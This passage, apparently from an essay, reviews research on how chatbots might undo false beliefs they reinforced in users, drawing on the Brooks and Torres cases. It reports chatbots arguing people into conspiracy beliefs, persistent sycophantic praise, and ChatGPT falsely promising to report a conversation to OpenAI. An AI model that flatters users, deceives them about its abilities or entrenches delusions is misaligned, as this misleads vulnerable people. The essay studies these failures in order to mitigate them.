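| Suggest an outside check | Models judged more fairly after consulting a copy without the biasing details | Tested on models, not on users |
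| Respond to distress without confirming the belief | Explicit guidance on responding to delusions made replies safer | Tested with simulated users |

The evidence for withdrawing an endorsement comes from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot instructed to argue either for or against it. The chatbots arguing for the theory substantially raised belief in it, and participants trusted them more than those arguing against it. Later corrections reversed the effect. This is encouraging because the participants were people and a chatbot had created the belief. But they had held it only for the length of an experiment, while Brooks had been reassured about his for three weeks.

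The chatbot should withdraw its flattery as well as its factual claims. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 published claims about language models on 20 models. Six of the eleven claims about sycophancy and deception were largely no longer true, and models now seldom abandon correct answers when challenged. But their tendency to praise whatever the user prefers had grown stronger. A newer chatbot might therefore retract "you woke me" but still leave the user believing they have a rare gift.

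It should also avoid a dramatic confession, which could become part of the story, as it did for Eugene Torres. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, advises companies not to let chatbots mislead users about the chatbots' abilities, and gives the example of ChatGPT falsely promising to report Brooks's conversation to OpenAI. The invented reply therefore gives no motive for the mistake and doesn't promise to report it.

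A chatbot could also run an outside check itself. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) let models consult a copy of themselves that hadn't seen the biasing information. In its sycophancy test, which used 60 disputes such as whether roommates should wash up straight after a meal, the biasing information was which side the user was on. In a spiral, the chatbot could send only the claim to a fresh copy and report the answer. Luthra's results suggest that the copy would often criticise the claim correctly. Brooks did much the same himself when he took his story to Gemini.

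The first two elements have the least support and are the hardest to get right. Models often misidentify who wrote what, so a model could wrongly tell users they had invented the awakening and attribute its own words to them. Software could reduce this risk by searching the log for the first mention of an idea and giving the model the exact message to quote. Users might still feel accused, or might reasonably reply that they had only asked a question.

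An experiment like the one by Costello and colleagues could test whether naming the origin of an idea helps correct a false belief. After a chatbot raised participants' belief in a false claim, half would get a plain correction, and half would get the same correction with an account of what the participant and the chatbot each contributed. If the second group's belief fell further, or stayed lower a month later, the account would be worth including.
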